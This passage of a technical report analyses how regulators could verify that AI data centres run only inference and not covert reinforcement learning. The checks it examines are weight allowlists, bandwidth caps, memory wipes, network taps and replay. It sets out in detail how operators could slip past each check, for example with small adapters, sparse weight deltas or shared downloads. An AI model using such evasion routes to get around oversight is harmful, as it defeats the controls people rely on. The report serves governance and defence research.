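A developer can register a model by its hash alone. But a list that accepts every hash automatically would not stop RL, since an operator could register all 288 versions a day. The regulator would have an exact count but would still have to judge whether it looks suspicious. To prevent RL, the regulator has to approve each entry or limit how many new ones an allocation may add. MIRI's system overview includes registration and approval among the rules that rival states might agree on. Developers would register every checkpoint during and after training, and each model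 would need approval before anyone used it, even inside the company that made it.

### Checking weights before they load

The most direct way to enforce a list of approved weights is to put a server that the verifier trusts between the operator's storage and the chips. The operator sends the weight file to this server, which computes the file's hash and looks for it on the list. If the server finds a match, it passes the file on to the chips. Otherwise, it blocks the transfer.

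MIRI suggested a server like this in its bandwidth study but did not build one. The hashing is routine, but it is much harder to make sure that no data reaches the chips by another route and that the chips keep running what the server approved.

Each adapter also needs its own entry on the list, because an approved base model with an unapproved adapter is a new policy version. The software that runs the model needs an entry too, because a program can change weights after loading them. With evolution strategies, for example, workers calculate the new weights themselves from seeds and scores, so there is no new weight file for the server to check.

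A verifier could in principle check what a chip is running through confidential computing, a set of security features in some processors that lets a chip sign a statement about the software and data it has loaded. According to *AViD Workshop 2026*, an account of a meeting on AI verification, the verifier would have to trust the chip's maker and how it manages its keys. Current versions also give limited protection against sophisticated physical attacks, and are usually impractical for the most powerful models, whose weights take up several terabytes.

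A check at loading therefore needs support from other measures. The verifier can limit the data that arrives by other routes, erase whatever has built up on the machines, or check that the outputs came from approved weights.

### How tight would an ingress cap have to be?

A cap on ingress makes every unapproved update slower to deliver. The delivery time is

time = size of update / cap

With a cap of 10 MB per second for each copy of the model, the full 1 TB takes 100,000 seconds, or about 28 hours. The 20 GB delta takes 2,000 seconds, or about 33 minutes. The table adds two tighter caps and the other kinds of update.

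| What the operator sends | Size | At 10 MB/s | At 1 MB/s | At 100 KB/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | 1 TB | 28 hours | 12 days | 116 days |
| Delta covering a long stretch of training | 80–480 GB | 2–13 hours | 22 hours to 6 days | 9–56 days |
| Delta covering 8 steps | up to 32 GB | up to 53 minutes | up to 9 hours | up to 4 days |
| Delta covering 1 step | 20 GB | 33 minutes | 5.6 hours | 2.3 days |
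| Adapter, 1% of the model | 10 GB | 17 minutes | 2.8 hours | 28 hours |
| Adapter, 0.04% of the model | 400 MB | 40 seconds | 7 minutes | 1.1 hours |

In the experiments on staleness, RL tolerated reload intervals equivalent to about 5.3 hours with models of up to 32 billion parameters, and about 21 hours with smaller ones. A cap of 10 MB per second would therefore rule out full updates but hardly hinder sparse deltas. The trainer would complete several more steps while each delta was being sent, so the next delta would be a little larger, but new versions could still reach the workers about once an hour.

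The cap would have to be about 1 MB per second to keep even a one-step delta from arriving within 5.3 hours. The 21-hour interval requires almost the same cap, because the delta would then cover 256 steps and take up at least 80 GB. MIRI's bandwidth study proposes 1 MB per second as a hard limit. That would leave enough bandwidth for text if the model runs on 16 chips, which MIRI estimates need about 0.3 MB per second when busy.

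No practical cap on incoming data would stop the smallest adapters. Keeping a 400 MB adapter from arriving within 5.3 hours would require a limit of about 21 KB per second, which is roughly the rate at which text flows into an average Google rack.

The cap also has to apply to each copy of the model separately. If the verifier capped only the combined ingress of a thousand-GPU cluster, at 140 MB per second for its 14 or so nodes, the nodes could download one copy and share it. Downloading the full model would then take two hours, and a 20 GB delta would take less than two and a half minutes. To prevent this, the verifier would also need to cap or remove the links between nodes.

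Under a cap of 10 MB per second, approved models would also take 28 hours to load. MIRI offers three solutions: averaging traffic over a longer period, making exceptions for infrequent bursts, or sending approved weights through a trusted server outside the cap. Either of the first two would also allow an RL update every few hours. Only the trusted server treats approved and unapproved weights differently, so a strict cap and an approved list depend on each other.

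Caps are the easiest of these measures to install. MIRI's study used ordinary software and still detected DiLoCo, a training method in which servers exchange results only once every 500 steps. The study also reports that Amodo Design, an engineering firm that builds verification prototypes, has used programmable network cards to limit the bandwidth of individual server trays. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* estimates that governments with a year to prepare could securely limit traffic to about 100 KB per second.

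### Images, video and Lucid Computing's design

Customers who send images or video need much more ingress than those who send text. Agents that operate a computer by looking at its screen need a steady supply of images, and robots may need more. An ingress cap high enough for these uses may be too high to stop weight updates.

*Traffic Shaping for Workload Classification*, by the AI verification company Lucid Computing, shows how large the difference is. Its design divides a data center into pods, each just large enough to serve the biggest permitted model. In the main example, a pod is one rack of 72 chips. Lucid Computing bases the cap on incoming data on the most input the chips could process. A pod can read at most about 450,000 tokens per second, which is 1.8 MB of text, or 5–6 MB with encryption and formatting. If customers send mostly images, the total rises to 30–60 MB. The proposed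 cap is 125 MB per second, more than twice the highest of these figures.

At 125 MB per second, a 20 GB delta would arrive in 160 seconds, well within a five-minute step, and a full 1 TB update would take about 2.2 hours. The cap alone would therefore not stop RL on a 1 TB model. Lucid Computing designed it instead to make it uneconomic to pre-train a model ten times larger than today's largest. Using Anthropic's Claude, the company estimated that such pre-training would take at least 350 times as much chip time with the restrictions as without them. It has not yet built the system or had anyone test it by attacking it.

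The design also has a router that sends each request to a random pod, which makes it hard for pods to exchange intermediate results during training. The router would do little against RL, because rollout workers don't need to exchange such results. The restriction on what goes in and out of each pod may help more. Each pod accepts only inference requests and returns only answers, while web search, code execution and other tools run outside it. If the software inside the pod really does refuse everything else, an operator would have no ordinary way to load new weights. Lucid Computing expects many services that use adapters to fit this arrangement easily, so the verifier would still have to check the adapters against a list.

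A regulator could answer the objection about video by setting different limits for different services, as MIRI recommends. The cap could be near 1 MB per second for pods that serve only text and looser for pods that accept video, where the verifier would have to rely on other checks.

### Wiping memory and reloading approved weights

A memory wipe erases any unapproved weights that have built up on a machine. But if the verifier doesn't trust the machine, it is hard to prove that the operator has erased everything.

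Amodo Design's *Memory Wipes* describes a method that fills a machine's memory with data the machine can't fake. The verifier sends a seed, which the machine uses to calculate a value for every location in memory. Each value is a hash that depends on earlier ones. The verifier then asks for the values at random locations and allows about a millisecond for each answer. The processor that Amodo Design tested can compute about 40,900 hashes in that time. A machine that had kept something else in its memory would need at least 65,536 hashes to rebuild a missing value, so its answer would be late.

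Amodo Design ran the basic procedure on a Raspberry Pi, a small hobby computer, and wiped more than 1,900 MB of its 2 GB of memory. It then tested the method on a server with H200 chips and scaled up the results to Nvidia's newer GB200 system. Wiping one GB200 tray would take about 43 minutes without its disks and about 24 hours with them. Amodo Design got the 24-hour figure by measuring how long it took to write 1 TB to one drive, about 95 minutes, and scaling that up to 15 TB. Filling several drives at once might shorten the wipe, and Amodo Design is also considering layouts that keep the disks outside the trays.

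After a wipe, the approved model returns through the checked channel. An operator running RL would then have to send the full difference between the current policy and the approved model. If the next wipe comes before this transfer finishes, the workers never run the new policy. The table shows how often wipes would have to happen, and what share of the chips' time they would take if each lasted 43 minutes.

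| Unapproved data | Cap per copy | Longest time between wipes | Time spent wiping |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 GB delta | 10 MB/s | 33 minutes | 56% |
| 20 GB delta | 1 MB/s | 5.6 hours | 11% |
| 10 GB adapter | 1 MB/s | 2.8 hours | 20% |
| 400 MB adapter | 1 MB/s | 7 minutes | 87% |

Wipes become more effective against sparse deltas as training goes on, because the policy moves further from the approved model. If the difference between them had grown to 80–480 GB, an operator with 10 MB per second of bandwidth would need 2 to 13 hours to resend it after every wipe. An adapter stays the same size, so resending it would take no longer late in the run than at the start.

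*Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* concludes that wipes would have to happen every few minutes, far more often than a 43-minute procedure allows. It says wipes may be impractical, partly because the verifier would have to account for more than 99.99% of a rack's memory. Amodo Design hopes to leave less than 1 GiB unwiped, which is too little for the 20 GB delta but enough for a 400 MB adapter.

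### Recording traffic and replaying samples

Replay checks whether approved weights produced the outputs, so it doesn't depend on how the weights reached the chips. In MIRI's design, it works as follows:

1. A network tap copies all traffic into and out of a group of machines, divides it into blocks and computes a hash of each block.
2. The verifier receives only the hashes. The operator keeps the traffic, with a record of which blocks belong to which request or file.
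3. Later, the verifier picks some hashes at random, and the operator must produce the matching data. If the data is missing or gives a different hash, the operator fails the check.
4. Computers in an isolated room inside the data center run the request again with the declared model and compare the result with the recorded answer. They also check that the model is on the approved list.
5. The verifier learns whether the sample passed, but doesn't see the conversation or the weights.

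A simple byte counter can show that 20 GB arrived at a cluster, but not whether it was a customer's video or a set of weights. If incoming data had to be recorded and hashed, the operator couldn't change it afterward without changing the hash. The verifier could then select that file and find out which it was.

The verifier needs to replay only a small share of the requests. If a share f of them used unapproved weights, the chance that k random replays include at least one is

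1 − (1 − f)ᵏ

If rollouts made up 1% of requests, 300 replays would have a 95% chance of including at least one. If the whole allocation were generating rollouts, a single replay would be enough.

That calculation assumes replay always detects the wrong weights. Early in an RL run, the policy differs only slightly from the approved model, and the two would often produce the same text. The difference should become easier to detect as training continues, but how soon depends on how closely the verifier can reproduce an answer.

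Even when an operator is honest, replaying its inference doesn't always reproduce the output exactly. Chips can add the same numbers in a different order and round them differently, which occasionally changes a token and then everything after it. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* says that prototypes in early use accept unexplained differences in about 1% of the output, and that this should be below 0.01% before anyone relies on replay to stop RL.

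Two remedies look promising. One is to rerun a job on identical hardware, which Cankaya, in *Catching misreporting about ML hardware use, Part III*, reports can establish the exact conditions that produced an output. Because this requires the verifier to use the same kind of equipment as the operator, Cankaya adds a rougher check on a separate device that the verifier controls. The other is to serve the model with software that always does the arithmetic in the same order. Thinking Machines uses such software in its training runs and reports that it slows them by about 5%.

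A mismatch could still have an innocent cause, such as a hardware fault. MIRI therefore wants both sides to agree beforehand on a series of increasingly detailed investigations that ends with a finding of error or cheating. Without such a process, a cheater could blame every failed check on a malfunction, or a few real malfunctions could cause a treaty to collapse.

### Can replay keep secrets?

Replay requires the operator to bring model weights and private conversations into a room with equipment that a rival relies on. In MIRI's design, at least three computers from different suppliers check each sample, including one that the operator trusts, one that the verifier trusts and one that a third party trusts. Data can enter the room only over one-way links, and a result can leave only if all the computers agree on it.

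These precautions would make stealing a model very slow. If data leaked at one kilobit per second, copying 1 TB would take about 250 years. But a customer's password or the main idea behind a new training method is very little data, and MIRI accepts that a leak of even a few bits could matter.

Zero-knowledge proofs could avoid the problem by letting the operator prove mathematically that the approved model produced an answer, without showing anyone the model or the conversation. In small tests, producing such a proof has taken more than a million times as long as the original computation. Proving a sample of one token in every billion, however, would add about 0.1% to the total computing. That figure would be much higher if each proof had to cover all the preceding text, and specialists disagree about whether it must. MIRI treats these proofs as a replacement for the isolated room if they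 become practical.

The taps are closer to existing technology than the room is. Stock exchanges and phone companies already use similar equipment, and Amodo Design's *Network Traffic Hashing* measures how fast ordinary processors and programmable network cards can hash traffic. In *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026) specify a tap that neither side would need to trust, because a simple glass splitter lets the operator see everything the device sends to the verifier. They expect a small team could build a demonstration device in a few months, but they haven't built one.

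Cankaya writes in *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* that researchers still need to find out whether manufacturers could produce enough secure taps on a realistic schedule. Cankaya recommends starting with a demonstration that adds taps to existing machines used only for inference.

Replay can also limit the computing available for rollouts. If the verifier measures the computing used by the declared requests and finds that it exceeds 95% of a cluster's capacity, less than 5% remains for anything else. According to *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?*, this is enough to stop RL from using the cluster effectively, though nobody had demonstrated a robust version of the method when the paper appeared.

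### Limiting the data behind each output

A bandwidth cap limits data per second, so an operator who waits long enough can deliver an update of any size. *Verifiable constraints on frontier training via proofs of compartmentalization*, a paper from the ICML 2026 machine learning conference, proposes a limit that doesn't depend on time.

A workload is compartmentalized if it consists of many separate jobs, each with a small input, a small output and a limited amount of computing. The operator first commits to a fixed package of weights and code, called P here. For every job, the output y must then follow from P and the input x alone:

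y = P(x), with x ≤ a bytes, y ≤ b bytes and computing ≤ c operations

An ordinary chatbot satisfies these conditions. Even a million-token prompt takes up only about 2 MB, and the fixed package supplies everything else. Large-scale training doesn't satisfy them, because each step starts from the weights and optimizer averages that the previous step produced, which take up 10–20 TB for a very large model. Treating one step as a separate job would require an input up to ten million times larger than the prompt.

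The same reasoning applies to rollouts from a changed policy. If the fixed package contains only the approved model, the job's input has to include the changes. With a limit of 2 MB, the 20 GB delta would be 10,000 times the limit, and even the 400 MB adapter would be 200 times the limit. Sending the update slowly wouldn't help, because the limit covers everything the output depends on, whenever it arrived. Of the updates discussed so far, only extreme cases such as the 26-byte adapter, or the seeds and scores of evolution strategies, would fit.

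The proposal also protects secrets better than ordinary replay. The operator can rerun the sampled jobs on its own equipment, while the verifier compares hashes and checks the sizes and the amount of computing. But because the verifier doesn't learn what is in the package, rollouts from every policy version would pass if the operator could commit to a new package every five minutes. The scheme therefore needs an approved list, or at least a strict limit on how often the package may change.

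The paper argues that a data center could not pass its checks while doing a frontier training run, even with an algorithm designed for the purpose. RL with a distant trainer differs because the monitored machines only generate text. The limit on inputs should still work there if the package stays fixed. This conclusion follows from the definition, and no published experiment appears to have tested it.

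### Plan A

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* combines most of these measures in a scenario called Plan A, which the group recommends but does not predict. In this scenario, the United States and China agree to slow AI development, and the world temporarily stops training new models. According to *A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A*, inspectors would probably use inference-only verification to check that training had stopped.

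Under the plan, operators would remove the fast cables between racks and accept a cap on the remaining traffic. Taps would record that traffic, the verifier would replay samples of it, and periodic wipes would clear the machines. The measures support one another. For instance, the cap limits what can accumulate between wipes, and replay can reveal an update small enough to get past both the cap and the wipes.

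Several questions about this combination remain open. One is how a verifier could tell whether a replayed program is training or inference if someone has deliberately obscured its code. If both the code and the weights had to be approved in advance, the verifier would only have to check that they match the approved versions. Nobody knows how far engineers can reduce the data that escapes through unmonitored channels, such as radio signals or message timing, or how much caps would slow the newest methods of training over slow connections. A rough extrapolation from a 72-billion-parameter model suggests that a cap of 10 MB per second per rack might slow the training of a trillion-parameter model only about tenfold.

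The engineering is at an early stage. Amodo Design reported on the status of the 17 engineering projects that taps and replay would require. According to the summary in *Fides*, an open-source test version of some of the plan's software, most had not started or were not on track, and Amodo rated memory wipes as uncertain. Lucid Computing plans a test site in Europe to find out which combinations survive attack and at what cost, as described in *Building an adversarial testbed for AI verification in Europe*.

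Small undeclared training sites would weaken any such scheme. Plan A estimates that a well-run covert project could obtain 0.1–1.4% of the world's AI computing power without being detected, according to a passage quoted in a discussion of *Additional research for Plan A*.

### Approving lawful changes quickly

An approved list would fail commercially if honest companies had to wait weeks to fix a faulty model, but for most of them the delay could be short. A company that releases a chatbot every few months could submit each version while still testing it. If a new release is faulty, the company can immediately return to the previous version, which is already on the list. A platform that receives about 25 new customer models a day would need automatic registration, perhaps with a limit on how many related versions each customer may add.

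Products that retrain on their users' behavior, such as Cursor's, are harder to accommodate because a person would have only a few hours to review each version. If the regulator accepts declared retraining, it could register new versions automatically. Otherwise, these products would have to run outside the inference-only allocation.

The approver also needs to know where new weights came from. Ritter and colleagues updated the rollout workers only once and still matched a conventional RL run of hundreds of steps. A cheater could present that update as an ordinary release, and a regulator who checked only the hash and the number of versions would approve it. Asking for a record of the training behind each new version would make this harder, especially if inspectors could check the record against the developer's declared training compute.

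Even if a list of approved weights were perfectly enforced, operators could still generate rollouts from a model on it. In Tian and colleagues' test, never updating the weights on the workers lowered average accuracy by only 1.6 percentage points compared with standard GRPO. The approved model would pass every check at loading, and replay would reproduce its answers exactly. To prevent this kind of training, the rule would have to restrict what operators do with the generated text, and inspectors would have to find the trainer that uses it.
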